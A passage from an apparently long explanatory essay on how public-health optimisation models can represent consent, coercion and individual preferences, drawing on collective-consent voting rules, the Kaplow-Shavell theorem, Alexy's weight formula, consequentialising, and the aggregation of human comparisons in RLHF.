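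The stand-in can also be too permissive. Even if the busy group's total stays at 9,340, different people may be infected, including some who would otherwise have escaped. Kollepara and colleagues note that an unequal vaccine programme never raises a group's chance of infection above what it would be with no vaccine. At an R0 of 9, a stand-in that uses no vaccination as its baseline would therefore allow the Melbourne plan that withholds vaccine from the young, even though they could easily be better off.

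Kollepara and colleagues worry that governments will choose disadvantaged groups to bear the extra infections because those groups have little political power. They point out that a government can instead reach herd immunity by reducing transmission in every group.

### Can everyone have a veto?

Respecting individual refusals is feasible when a clinic can vaccinate one person and not another, but a school closure or a distancing rule affects a whole town. If each of 100,000 residents independently has a 99.9% chance of accepting a policy, the chance that nobody refuses is practically zero. Even if each resident's chance of accepting is 99.999%, the chance that nobody refuses rises to only about 37%. If closing the schools and keeping them open both required unanimous consent, the optimiser might have no permitted option.

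Medical ethics avoids much of this problem by limiting what requires consent. Patients can refuse surgery, but they can't veto the rules of an organ waiting list, even though those rules may decide whether they live. The requirement can also lapse when refusal would put other people in severe danger, which raises the separate question of when compulsion is justified. A modeller using a consent constraint therefore has to list the acts it covers. Almost anyone would include compulsory injections. Restaurant closures would probably be left out, and it is harder to say whether the list should include confining people to their homes.

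Another approach is to ask what a group as a whole accepts. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). In their model, each voter ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. A rule then returns the options society permits, which may be all or none, and someone else chooses among them. This works like a constraint, since an optimiser could search the permitted options for the one with the lowest loss.

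The simplest rule is an approval threshold, which permits every option that at least a given share of voters accept. A majority threshold permits an option that 40% of voters reject, whether they mildly dislike it for different reasons or all consider it one of the worst available.

Dong and colleagues give united minorities a veto in proportion to their size, adapting an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if every member rejects it and

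share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − (group's share of voters)

With ten voters and ten options, three voters can block an option that they all reject if each ranks the same eight or more options above it. Seven aren't enough, because three voters must rank more than 70% of the options above the one they block. Two voters can block an option only if both reject it and rank it last, and one voter alone can't block any option.

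These vetoes depend on the number of options. Suppose the three voters agree that only seven of the ten options are better than the one they reject, so they can't block it. If someone adds an eleventh option that all three also prefer, the share of better options rises from 70% to 73% (8/11), and they can block it. With eleven options, a single voter can also block an option by rejecting it and ranking it last.

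This can leave only an option that nobody accepts. Suppose there are eleven options, and each of the ten voters rejects a different one of the first ten, ranks it last, and accepts the other nine. Nobody accepts the eleventh option, and everybody ranks it second to last. Single vetoes then block the first ten options, even though nine voters accept each of them, and only the eleventh remains. Dong and colleagues discuss a similar example and say that a rule could reasonably permit all the widely accepted options instead, where less protection for minorities is appropriate.

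Dong and colleagues prefer a version that makes unpopular options easier to block. It replaces the group's share of voters with the group's size divided by the number of voters who accept the option. If three voters reject an option and seven accept it, the ratio is 3/7, so the three need to agree on only six better options out of ten. If more than half of all voters reject an option, they can always block it. They prove that at least half the voters support every option this rule permits. The rule doesn't resolve the strange case above, but it returns no options there instead of the one nobody accepts.

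The rules were tested on five datasets: 319 sets of AI-written answers to ethical questions, 600 computer-generated elections, nine surveys about real political elections, and 60 elections each on kidney allocation and the behaviour of self-driving cars. The majority threshold permitted options that a united minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 sets of answers and 37 of the 60 kidney elections. The proportional veto permitted options with less than majority support in 52 of the sets of answers and in every political, kidney and car election. In the typical political election, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option the veto permitted. The preferred rule made neither mistake on any dataset.

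It often permitted answers that some people rejected even when everyone accepted another one. This happened in 132 of the 175 sets that included a unanimously accepted answer. Dong and colleagues therefore add a final step that removes these cases by comparing the remaining answers in pairs.

The experiments show that the failures the mathematics predicts are common in realistic data, but they don't show that people would feel bound by the results. In the kidney elections, the researchers calculated votes on 100 made-up patients from weights that 301 people gave in a survey. In the elections about cars, each "voter" was a country. Even a real vote wouldn't turn a refusal into consent. If a council uses the preferred rule and permits a compulsory injection, a resident who voted against it still hasn't agreed to have it.

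### When everyone would prefer the other option

Any term that values consent itself, rather than its effects on well-being, is open to an objection from the law professor Louis Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they proved that a score that gives weight to anything besides people's well-being will sometimes rank one option above another that everyone prefers. The proof assumes that the score is continuous in some good that everybody wants, such as money, so a small enough change in how much of it people have can't make the score jump.

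1. If the score depends on something besides well-being, there must be two situations, X and Y, in which everyone is equally well off but X scores higher.
2. Change Y by giving everyone a little more money, and call the result Z. Everyone is better off in Z than in Y, and therefore better off than in X.
3. Because the score is continuous, the amount of money can be small enough that Z still scores below X. The score then ranks X above Z, although everyone is better off in Z.

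For example, suppose a score adds up the well-being of three people and subtracts 5 if an agency acts without their consent. In X, the agency has consent and each person's well-being is 10, so the score is 30. In Y, each person's well-being is still 10 but the agency doesn't have consent, so the score is 25. In Z, the agency doesn't have consent either, but each person's well-being is 11, so the score is 28. The agency chooses X because it has the highest score, even though all three people would be better off in Z.

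Well-being here already includes any distress or resentment people feel because nobody asked them. The 5 points represent the value of consent beyond its importance to the people concerned.

Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Howard Chang pointed out in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that it covers only theories that meet certain conditions, including continuity and independence. Independence means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are available. An agency that gives up independence can discard every option that is worse for everyone than some other option, which removes X when Z is available, and then choose the remaining option that best respects consent. But this is the two-step method that made the choice between P and R depend on whether S was available in the equity example. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the disputed assumptions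 are compelling and that most philosophers who reject welfarism would accept them.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a narrower objection to the theorem. They accept it for a single society with fixed preferences. But many theorists also define welfarism as requiring every society to use the same rule for combining people's well-being, and the theorem can't establish that without further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell agree but consider this irrelevant, because the principles they are criticising, such as making the punishment fit the crime, already count something besides well-being within one society. A penalty for acting without consent does the same.

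Someone who cares about consent could also reject the Pareto principle, but how plausible this is depends on what "better off" means. If it means health as doctors measure it, everyone could be better off under a treatment that they all refuse, and it seems reasonable to side with the patients. Kaplow and Shavell use "better off" to mean that everyone prefers Z to X, taking into account whatever they care about. Choosing X for the sake of people who would all rather have Z is much harder to defend.

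Making consent a hard constraint leaves the conflict in place. The theorem no longer applies directly, because a constraint excludes options instead of scoring them, but the constraint still rules out Z, which everyone prefers. With the penalty of 5, the agency would switch to Z if Z raised the three people's total well-being by more than 5. The constraint gives consent lexical priority over well-being, so the agency would reject Z even if each person gained 1,000.

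In practice, the agency can often remove the conflict by asking for consent. If all three people understand Z and prefer it, they can say yes, and then neither the penalty nor the constraint counts against Z. The conflict remains when there is no time to ask or when the burden of asking would outweigh the policy's benefit. If well-being means more than getting what one prefers, the conflict also remains when people refuse something that would be good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding that there isn't time to correct. The operation would prevent a moderate disability, but current medical practice forbids doctors from strapping the patient down to perform it.

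## Coercion: measuring lost freedom and judging whether it is justified

Unlike doctors, public health officials often have legal powers to coerce people, which means making them comply by force or by the threat of a penalty. A £50 fine for going out is coercion, and so is a police officer at the door who keeps residents in. A leaflet that gives residents honest reasons to stay at home is persuasion, and a £50 payment to anyone who stays in is an incentive. If the buses stop because the drivers are ill, going out becomes inconvenient, but nobody is using force or threats.

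Incentives and penalties can be hard to tell apart, since the payment and the fine both make staying in worth £50 more. The usual test, which owes much to Robert Nozick, is whether refusing leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, or than they are entitled to be. Residents who turn down the payment are no worse off, while those who pay the fine lose £50. If the town instead collects £50 from everybody and returns it to those who stay in, it may call the refund an incentive, but the scheme works the same way as the fine.

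How much freedom a policy takes away is a separate question from whether the policy is justified. Imprisoning a murderer takes away far more freedom than fining someone a small amount for criticising the government, yet most people think only the prison sentence is justified.

### Measuring lost freedom

Volunteers at the Oxford Coronavirus Government Response Tracker recorded the pandemic policies of 185 countries and territories from 2020 to 2022. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* explains how the project combined some of these records into a single score, the average of nine metrics that each run from 0 to 100. The metrics cover closures of schools, workplaces and public transport; cancelled events; limits on gatherings, domestic movement and international travel; stay-at-home requirements; and public information campaigns.

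*The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* lists four levels for the school metric: no measures, a recommendation to close, required closure of some schools, and required closure of all. If the levels are evenly spaced, recommending closure adds 3.7 points to the index (33 ÷ 9) and ordering every school to close adds 11.1 (100 ÷ 9). The index therefore distinguishes advice from orders, but it gives advice a third of the weight of an order to close every school. A full-scale information campaign coerces nobody, yet it also adds 11.1 points, the same as confining the whole population under the strictest stay-at-home order.

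None of the nine metrics covers the size of the penalties. Jamrozik notes that Australian residents could be fined around $5,000 for meeting in a park. The index also gives a country the score of its strictest region, so it can rise sharply when a single province locks down. These choices are reasonable in a tool for comparing governments' responses, and Our World in Data warns that a higher score doesn't mean a better response. But a modeller who used the index to measure lost freedom would also be penalising public information campaigns, which don't restrict anyone.

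Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to avoid restrictions. *Subjective burden of government-imposed Covid-19 restrictions in Switzerland* describes a 2022 survey that asked people to imagine 12 months of compulsory masks in public, no restaurants, clubs or gyms, and no travel. They then chose between that year and a period of normal life, which started at 12 months and was shortened to 10, 8 and so on. Someone who considers 8 normal months as good as 12 restricted ones gives a year under these rules a QALY weight of 0.67. If everyone in a town of 100,000 felt the same, the town would lose about 1,280 QALYs in two weeks of restrictions, as much as if 64 people each lost 20 healthy years.

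This gives lost freedom a unit that a loss function can use, but the answers reflect lost enjoyment as well as lost freedom. A person who never travels or eats out may report almost no loss, although the ban applies to them too. A keen traveller might report the same loss if volcanic ash, rather than a ban, had grounded every flight. A survey could separate the two by describing the same closures once as the result of a natural disaster and once as a legal order. The difference between the answers would show how much people mind being forced. But it would still include resentment of fair rules and leave out unjust rules that people had got used to.

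In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary policies that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much of one thing people would trade for another. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an online experiment in Portugal with 2,191 responses, in which the worst possible outcome was 250 deaths a day. The table shows how many deaths a day each change would have to prevent during the first half of 2021 for people to accept it.

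| Change | Deaths prevented per day |
|---|---|
| A strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions | 24 |
| 30% of students with impaired education instead of 10% | 25 |
| Losing 30% of one's income instead of 10% | 47 |
| 45% of people at risk of poverty instead of 25% | 101 |

A strict lockdown was therefore about half as bad as losing another 20% of one's income. Twenty-four deaths a day is about 4,300 over six months. Portugal has a little over 10 million people, so respondents would in effect put roughly 2,400 people under the stricter rules for half a year to prevent one death.

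A modeller could use that rate directly, but it doesn't measure only what people lose. The respondents were choosing rules for the whole country, so their answers combine what they would accept for themselves with what they would impose on others. A retired person with a large garden may have chosen a lockdown that would mainly burden families in small flats.

The design of an experiment can also leave coercion out. *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) asked Dutch adults to choose between ways of ending a lockdown. It described each policy by seven effects, including those on health, education and income, and not by what the policy would allow or forbid. Respondents could not have told a voluntary policy from a police-enforced one with the same effects. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Mühlbacher,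 Sadler and Jordan, 2022) did set out to include individual rights among the things people traded off.

Such data have a practical use even if they don't measure freedom well. Krauth, Oedingen and colleagues (2021), in *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany*, surveyed 1,020 people in April 2020 because lockdown rules depend on acceptance and compliance. A policy that most people accept probably needs less enforcement.

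In experiments described in *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies*, participants rated the threat from lifting COVID-19 measures at 5.44 out of 7 on average, and the restriction of liberty from keeping them even higher. These ratings don't show that participants wanted the measures lifted. The scales measure how strongly people agree with statements such as "I am restricted in my freedom", and a person can agree completely while thinking the restriction is right.

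### Tests for justified coercion

Public health ethics has its own tests for when officials may override liberty and other values. The best known come from a group led by the ethicist James Childress, as ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues (2010), in *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health*, explain. There are five conditions:

- effectiveness: the policy protects public health;
- proportionality: its benefits outweigh the infringement;
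- necessity: no less troubling alternative would achieve the goal;
- least infringement: officials keep the infringement as small as possible;
- public justification: officials explain and defend the infringement to the public.

*Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Sagbakken, Frich and colleagues, 2013) applies these conditions to the widespread practice of watching patients take each dose of their medicine. A review of 11 trials found no important difference in cure or completion of treatment between observed patients and those who took the medicine at home by themselves. Observation can also be a heavy burden. In Addis Ababa, patients had to attend a clinic every day for two months, and only one of the ten patients the researchers followed for half a year kept his job. In Norway, some patients who asked to manage their own medicine reported veiled threats to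 involve the police. Patients in both countries said nobody had properly explained why the rules were necessary.

If the trials are right, routine supervision fails the necessity test, and the way staff enforced it failed the public justification test. Only a few dozen patients were interviewed, so we can't tell how common the threats were, but the necessity test doesn't depend on the interviews.

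In an epidemic, the effect of coercion is harder to measure because people also change their behaviour voluntarily. Suppose a town would have 1,000 days in hospital with no policy, 650 if the council advised people to stay at home, and 600 if it ordered them to. The order prevents 400 days, but advice alone would prevent 350, so the coercion prevents only 50. Jamrozik argues that voluntary changes accounted for a large part of the apparent effect of early lockdowns in northern Italy and the United States. Jamrozik also cites a comparison of German jurisdictions, which found no difference in COVID-19 incidence between those with a night-time curfew and those without. That kind of comparison could miss a small effect, but the result counts against the view that curfews were clearly necessary.

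Jamrozik's version of the principle of least restriction applies only when officials expect two policies to be equally effective, in which case they should choose the less restrictive one. The advice and the order are not equally effective, so officials have to use proportionality to judge whether 50 days in hospital justify the coercion.

A framework by Nancy Kass, which ten Have and colleagues also review, is stricter. It rules out coercion whenever a less restrictive programme would achieve "comparable" goals. Suppose the council takes "comparable" to mean at least 80% of the best available reduction in hospital days. If a full lockdown is possible and would prevent 450 days, the requirement is 360. Advice prevents only 350, so the council issues the order. If the lockdown is not an option, the best available reduction is 400 days and the requirement falls to 320. Advice now meets it,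 so the order is unjustified.

No loss function that scores each policy separately can produce both results, as was also true of the rule that first discarded options worse for everyone. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) gives a similar example, a rule that permits any act producing at least 80% of the best available well-being. The council could avoid the problem by fixing a target in advance, such as preventing 300 hospital days.

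Public justification depends on what officials tell people and whether their reasons are good, so no forecast of illness or confinement can establish it.

### Putting proportionality into numbers

Constitutional courts in many countries use related tests. A judge asks whether a restriction serves its purpose and whether a milder one would do, then balances the restriction against its purpose. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* calls the balancing stage the core of the analysis, but some critics say that it isn't a rational method at all. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, replied that balancing has a definite structure, and set it out in what he called the weight formula. For a law that restricts liberty to protect health, it is

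weight = (I × W × R for liberty) ÷ (I × W × R for health)

I is how serious the interference with liberty would be, or how serious the harm to health would be without the law. W is the importance of each value in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Alexy gives I and W the values 1, 2 and 4, for light, moderate and serious. R is 1 for a reliable assumption, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. If the formula's result is above 1, liberty prevails and the law is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the law stands, and if it is exactly 1, the legislature may decide.

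Consider a curfew that restricts liberty moderately and aims to prevent serious harm to health. It is certain that the curfew restricts liberty, but only plausible that it slows the disease. If liberty and health are equally important in the abstract, W cancels out:

(2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1

The legislature may therefore choose whether to impose the curfew. If a judge reads the German comparison and lowers the reliability on the health side to ¼, the weight rises to 2 and the curfew is disproportionate.

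As with the severity grades for illness, the result depends on the numbers chosen for the three grades. If they were 1, 2 and 3, the original weight would be 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, and the curfew would be disproportionate even without the new evidence. If they were 1, 3 and 9, the weight would be 3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67, and the curfew would stand.

The legal scholar Thomas Riehm argues that the formula's scale isn't transparent and its arithmetic is faulty. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* objects that judges can choose whatever inputs produce the result they want, and that three factors can't capture what is at stake in a conflict over human rights. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* acknowledges Alexy's great influence, especially on courts in Latin America, but argues that his theory doesn't describe how proportionality works in Germany.

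Alexy can answer some of this. The formula is a way of arranging premises, like the deduction by which a judge applies a rule to a case, and the premises of both have to come from elsewhere. It can still help two judges who disagree about a curfew see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how bad it is to be kept indoors. A modeller could also use it as a constraint, excluding every policy with a weight above 1 and minimising disease among the rest. But the judgement that the coercion is justified would then come from whoever graded the inputs.

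### Same outcomes, different means

In two imaginary towns, 95% of adults are vaccinated and the other 5% have medical exemptions. Westtown achieved this with a campaign. Easttown threatened to fine anyone who refused £1,000, and everybody without an exemption complied, so nobody paid. The towns have the same number of infections, side effects and days in hospital. Many people would still think that Easttown's council has something to justify that Westtown's doesn't. This suggests an argument against relying on a loss function to choose between such policies:

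1. A loss function depends only on the outcomes it scores.
2. A voluntary campaign and a mandate can have the same recorded outcomes.
3. They then have the same loss.
4. The campaign may nevertheless be permissible when the mandate is not.
5. The loss therefore can't determine which policies are permissible.

The tuberculosis trials are close to a real example. A loss function that counted only cures and completed treatments would give almost the same score to watching patients swallow their pills as to trusting them to do so.

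Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could reject the fourth premise by pointing to likely differences between the towns. Easttown's residents may have feared the fine, or may trust the council less next time. A modeller could try to measure such effects and add them to the loss. But if the residents of both towns are equally content and equally trusting, a welfarist must say that the mandate was no worse than the campaign. Anyone who disagrees values freedom from coercion for more than its effect on well-being, so Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies to their view, as it did with consent.

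Zarebski and colleagues leave coercion out of their vaccination loss. They mention it among the values that a loss function may be unable to represent because the relevant outcomes are not feasible to quantify. But some of the relevant facts are easy to count. Easttown's council, for example, knows how many people it threatened with a fine and how large the fine was.

### Describing the outcome to include the coercion

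This points to the main reply, which philosophers call consequentialising. It means constructing a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as a moral theory that isn't about consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the standard view is now that an act's outcome is everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. The outcome in Easttown therefore includes the council's threat to its residents. If the loss adds a penalty for each person threatened, the campaign scores better than the mandate.

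The second premise is then true only of the outcomes that a particular model records. So the argument shows a gap in many existing models, but it doesn't prove that a loss function can't represent coercion.

A harder case for the reply is a duty not to coerce one person even to prevent two others from being coerced. Suppose North council can confine one resident by force this week. If it doesn't, South council will confine two people next week. Neither outcome is better for anyone's health. Many people think North should still refrain. But an optimiser that penalises every confinement equally will confine the resident, however large the penalty.

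Brown proves that no single ranking can represent such a duty. In one possible outcome, only North coerces someone, and in another, only South does. If either agent must choose between these outcomes, its duty is to choose the one in which the other does the coercing. A shared loss function would therefore have to give each outcome a lower loss than the other, which is impossible.

North could instead use its own loss function, in which its own acts count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual rationale, that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts. If North counts its own confinements three times, it refrains in the case above. But suppose that North, rather than South, will confine the two people next week. Those confinements also count three times, so North again confines one person now. To prevent this, North has to give extra weight only to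 what it does now.

| Weights in North's loss | Confine one now, or South confines two later | Confine one now, or North confines two later |
|---|---|---|
| Every confinement counts 1 | 1 against 2: confines | 1 against 2: confines |
| North's own count 3 | 3 against 2: refrains | 3 against 6: confines |
| North's own count 3 now and 1 later | 3 against 2: refrains | 3 against 2: refrains |

The last set of weights passes both tests, but it has the odd consequence that North can reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose that on Monday North considers confining two people on Friday to prevent harm equal to 4 on the same scale. Monday's loss counts the confinements as 2, so North adopts the plan. By Friday they count as 6, so North cancels it. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, makes a related complaint about lying. To represent a duty not to lie even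 to prevent many later lies, a theory must treat my lie now as many times worse than other people's lies, or even my own future ones. That is hard to believe as a claim about how bad lies are.

A constraint that forbids North from confining anyone gives the same answer on Monday and Friday, and it needs no multiplier. But it may exclude every option if North will end up confining someone whatever it does. Brown points out that some moral theories imply that every available act can be wrong. A complete ranking of a finite list can't represent this, because at least one option always comes first.

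Philosophers disagree about whether separate losses for North and South still count as consequentialism. Brown thinks they don't, because then there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a theory with one shared standard of value can include such duties. For a modeller, the label matters less than who will use the model. One council can minimise its own loss, but anyone building a national model to advise both councils has to specify whose coercion to count three times.

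### Where the penalty comes from

Even if the weights can be made to give the right verdicts, somebody has to choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general method, which is to rank the outcomes of acts that a moral theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids. Suppose North's councillors believe they may confine one person to prevent four confinements elsewhere, but not to prevent two. If they choose a weight of 3, the optimiser's output will match both judgements, but only because they chose the weight to fit them.

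Some philosophers think this is no defect. Schroeder discusses Jamie Dreier's suggestion that we have hardly any idea of a good outcome apart from what we ought to choose. If Dreier is right, every moral theory can be said to maximise the good. But then calling an outcome better can't be a reason for choosing it, because it only repeats that we should. Schroeder replies that many people who believe in constraints have a clear idea of goodness, such as happiness, and think it is one of several things that bear on what to do, so they can hold that a mandate has the better outcome and is still wrong.

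The circularity is less serious when a modeller sets the penalty using a few clear cases and then applies it to unclear ones. The philosopher Seth Lazar recommends consequentialising to find out what a theory with constraints implies when the facts are uncertain. Suppose officials agree that they may quarantine 100 people if this is certain to save one life, but not if it would save none. They set the penalty for 100 quarantines equal to one death. They then consider quarantining 100 people for a 2% chance of stopping an outbreak that would kill 60. This would save an expected 1.2 lives, so the optimiser recommends quarantine.

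The officials had not reached this verdict by themselves. But it relies on multiplying lives by probabilities, and Schroeder notes that many believers in constraints reject this way of describing acts. They might say that officials may confine people known to be dangerous, but not people who have a small chance of being dangerous. The original penalty can't settle that dispute, because the cases used to set it involved no uncertainty.

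One penalty is also unlikely to fit every kind of coercion. Childress and colleagues consider it especially hard to justify coercing people whose voluntary behaviour mainly affects themselves. On that view, two weeks of forced isolation would need a larger penalty if it protected only the isolated person than if it protected the neighbours, although the loss of freedom is the same. It might also matter whether the person had broken an earlier agreement, or whether officials had offered compensation. A modeller can give each combination its own penalty, but has then mostly decided when coercion is justified before running the optimiser.

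The weights may also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict. A resident who asks why North didn't confine them would presumably rather hear that they have a right to go where they please than that North counts its own confinements three times. Defenders of consequentialising reply that the weight can be justified by the respect North owes the resident, which gives North a reason to prefer outcomes in which it doesn't use force. That explanation is possible, but it isn't part of the loss function, so officials who had to justify a confinement in public would need to state it separately.

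Schroeder also warns that the simplest version of a model tends to become the default. In 1996, Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the DALY for an ethical value only if there was broad agreement on it. He cited much evidence that people care how health is distributed, but the evidence conflicted on the details, so he left distribution out. People disagree at least as much about how bad coercion is. A modeller who waits for them to agree will leave the penalty for coercion at zero, so threatening people will add nothing to the loss.

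## Individual preferences

When people disagree about how bad coercion is, a modeller can ask them what they want or watch what they choose. Either method gives numbers that an optimiser can use, but the numbers may represent what people want, what is good for them, or what they think society should do. Suppose a retired man with weak lungs plays bowls at a club every week. During an epidemic he still wants to go, although it would be bad for his health. He also thinks the town should close its clubs before its schools. An optimiser would keep the club open to satisfy his preference, but close it to protect his health or to follow his opinion about the town's priorities. His opinion would be a reason to close the club even if his lungs were healthy.

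Many economists and some philosophers hold that a person is better off whenever they get what they prefer, which would remove the gap between preference and welfare. In Derek Parfit's counterexample, you meet a stranger on a train who has a serious illness. You hope the stranger recovers, and they do, but you never find out. The recovery satisfies your preference, but it doesn't seem to make your life any better. Defenders usually reply that only some preferences count, such as those about one's own life or those a person would have with full information, but no survey or sales record measures these directly.

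### Working back from choices

Economists call the preferences they infer from behaviour "revealed preferences". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use for this. It assumes that people tend to choose what they want more, but not every time. For two options:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

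Utility measures how much the person wants an option, and β measures how consistently they choose the option they want more. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1 and option A's utility is 1 higher than option B's, they choose A 73% of the time.

A modeller who sees someone choose A 73% of the time can use the formula to infer only the product of β and the difference in utility. A difference of 2 with a β of 0.5 fits as well as a difference of 1 with a β of 1. A negative β can also fit, which would mean that the person wants B but usually chooses wrongly. Someone who buys cigarettes on 73% of trips to the shop may want them, or may be trying to give up and failing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the implausible ones.

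Choices also depend on circumstances. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from the reviews researchers write of one another's papers. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words, and a junior researcher with a 60-hour week writes 400 words at midnight. If the designers take length as a sign of care, they will collect more data from the professor. The assistant then suits professors better, so professors use it more and supply still more data.

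Epidemic modellers use preferences differently, to predict what people will do. Zachreson and colleagues describe work by Chang and others that simulates people who change their behaviour when they think infection is likely, and they see it as a step towards including autonomy in models. But a preference can improve the forecast without being counted in the loss. If frightened residents stay at home, a loss that counts only days in hospital falls, but it doesn't include what those residents gave up.

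### What pooled comparisons lose

Chatbot developers apply the same formula to comparisons from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which scores each answer, so that the formula predicts those picks as well as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores while keeping it fairly close to how it behaved before.

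Suppose ten people compare answers A and B. Six prefer A by 1 unit of utility, and four prefer B by 5. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, so the training favours A. But B's total utility is higher by 14, because the four gain 20 from it and the six lose 6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the reward model represents a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everybody's picks.

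The result can improve if people are less consistent. People waver more when they care less, so their wavering contains some information about strength of preference. With a β of 1, the six pick A 73% of the time, while the four pick B 99% of the time. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model favours B. With a β of 3, the six pick A 95% of the time, and A again wins a majority of the comparisons, at 57%.

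Even when people waver in their choices, their comparisons may not show which answer has the higher total utility. Suppose β is 1 and, out of 100 people, 68 slightly prefer A by 1 and 32 strongly prefer B by 5. The comparisons split almost exactly 50:50, although total utility is 92 higher for B. If we swap the letters, total utility is 92 higher for A, but the split stays almost the same. When each person compares the answers only once, no method can tell the two populations apart.

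Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. If everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

Dividing the utilities by 5 puts the example with a β of 1 on this scale and raises β to 5. The formula then gives about 2.5, so in the worst case people would get only about 40% of the average utility they could have had, even with unlimited data.

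When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this limit, even if training can change the chatbot's behaviour freely. If training must keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback chooses a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion stays at about β ÷ 2 in both settings, which is almost the best possible.

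These worst cases show that the choice of method matters as well as the amount of data, but they don't show that today's chatbots lose this much. The result also concerns only average utility, and a method that does well on average may still serve a minority badly.

### Arrow's theorem and strength of preference

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general limit on combining preferences. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

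- it works whatever rankings people have;
- the group's ranking is complete and has no cycles;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- there is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting violates the condition against cycles. Suppose one resident ranks open schools above part-time schools above closed schools, a second ranks part-time above closed above open, and a third ranks closed above open above part-time. Two of the three prefer open to part-time, two prefer part-time to closed, and two prefer closed to open.

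RLHF violates the condition that only the two options matter. Gölz and colleagues show that, without the requirement to stay close to the earlier chatbot, RLHF selects the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, a method known as Borda voting. Suppose three people rank answer A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. If everyone compares every pair, B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six, so B comes first. If the two people then move C to last place, ranking B above A above C, A wins eight comparisons and B still wins seven. A now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

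A modeller can avoid the theorem's conclusion if people's preferences follow certain patterns. For example, if each person has an ideal quarantine length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, the median ideal length beats every other length in a majority vote. Such a winner is less likely to exist when policies differ in several ways at once.

Another way to avoid Arrow's problem is to use the strength of people's preferences, as the sum that favoured B by 14 did. But Amartya Sen showed that the problem remains if each person's utilities are on a private scale, like Ana's and Ben's ratings of quarantine and fever. The sum is meaningful only if the 5 and the 1 are in the same unit, and choices alone can't establish that. A common assumption is that everyone's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. With only answers A and B available, every difference is then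 1, so A wins by six to four and the strength of the minority's preference is not counted. Gölz and colleagues assume less, since they let a person's utilities cover only part of the range from 0 to 1. But they use the same β for everyone, which assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences.

### Deprivation and preferences about other people

Even an accurate measure of preferences may be a poor guide to what people need. Amartya Sen often cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. An optimiser that allocated doctors by complaints would send nearly all of them to the men, but Sen thought the widows were in worse health and had learned to expect little. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences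 that people have lowered to fit poor circumstances.

The fact that a preference has adapted is not enough reason for a modeller to correct it. A critic could also call the high ratings that disabled people often give their own lives adaptive, but many of them would say that they know more about disability than people who only imagine it. Their data look like the widows' data. To treat the widows as mistaken and the disabled people as well informed, a modeller needs other evidence, such as medical examinations, and a view about what people are entitled to expect.

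Some economists propose "laundering" preferences, or removing the effects of error, addiction and similar influences before counting them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this brings in outside standards, because somebody must decide what counts as full information or undue pressure, and the preferences can't settle that. A defender of laundering could accept this and still think that lightly corrected preferences are better than officials' guesses.

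People also have preferences about other people's lives. Suppose a vaccination clinic at a migrant hostel would benefit the residents by 100 units in total, but 300 neighbours each dislike the idea by 0.5 units out of prejudice. If the loss counts every preference, the neighbours' total of 150 outweighs the residents' 100, and the optimiser cancels the clinic.

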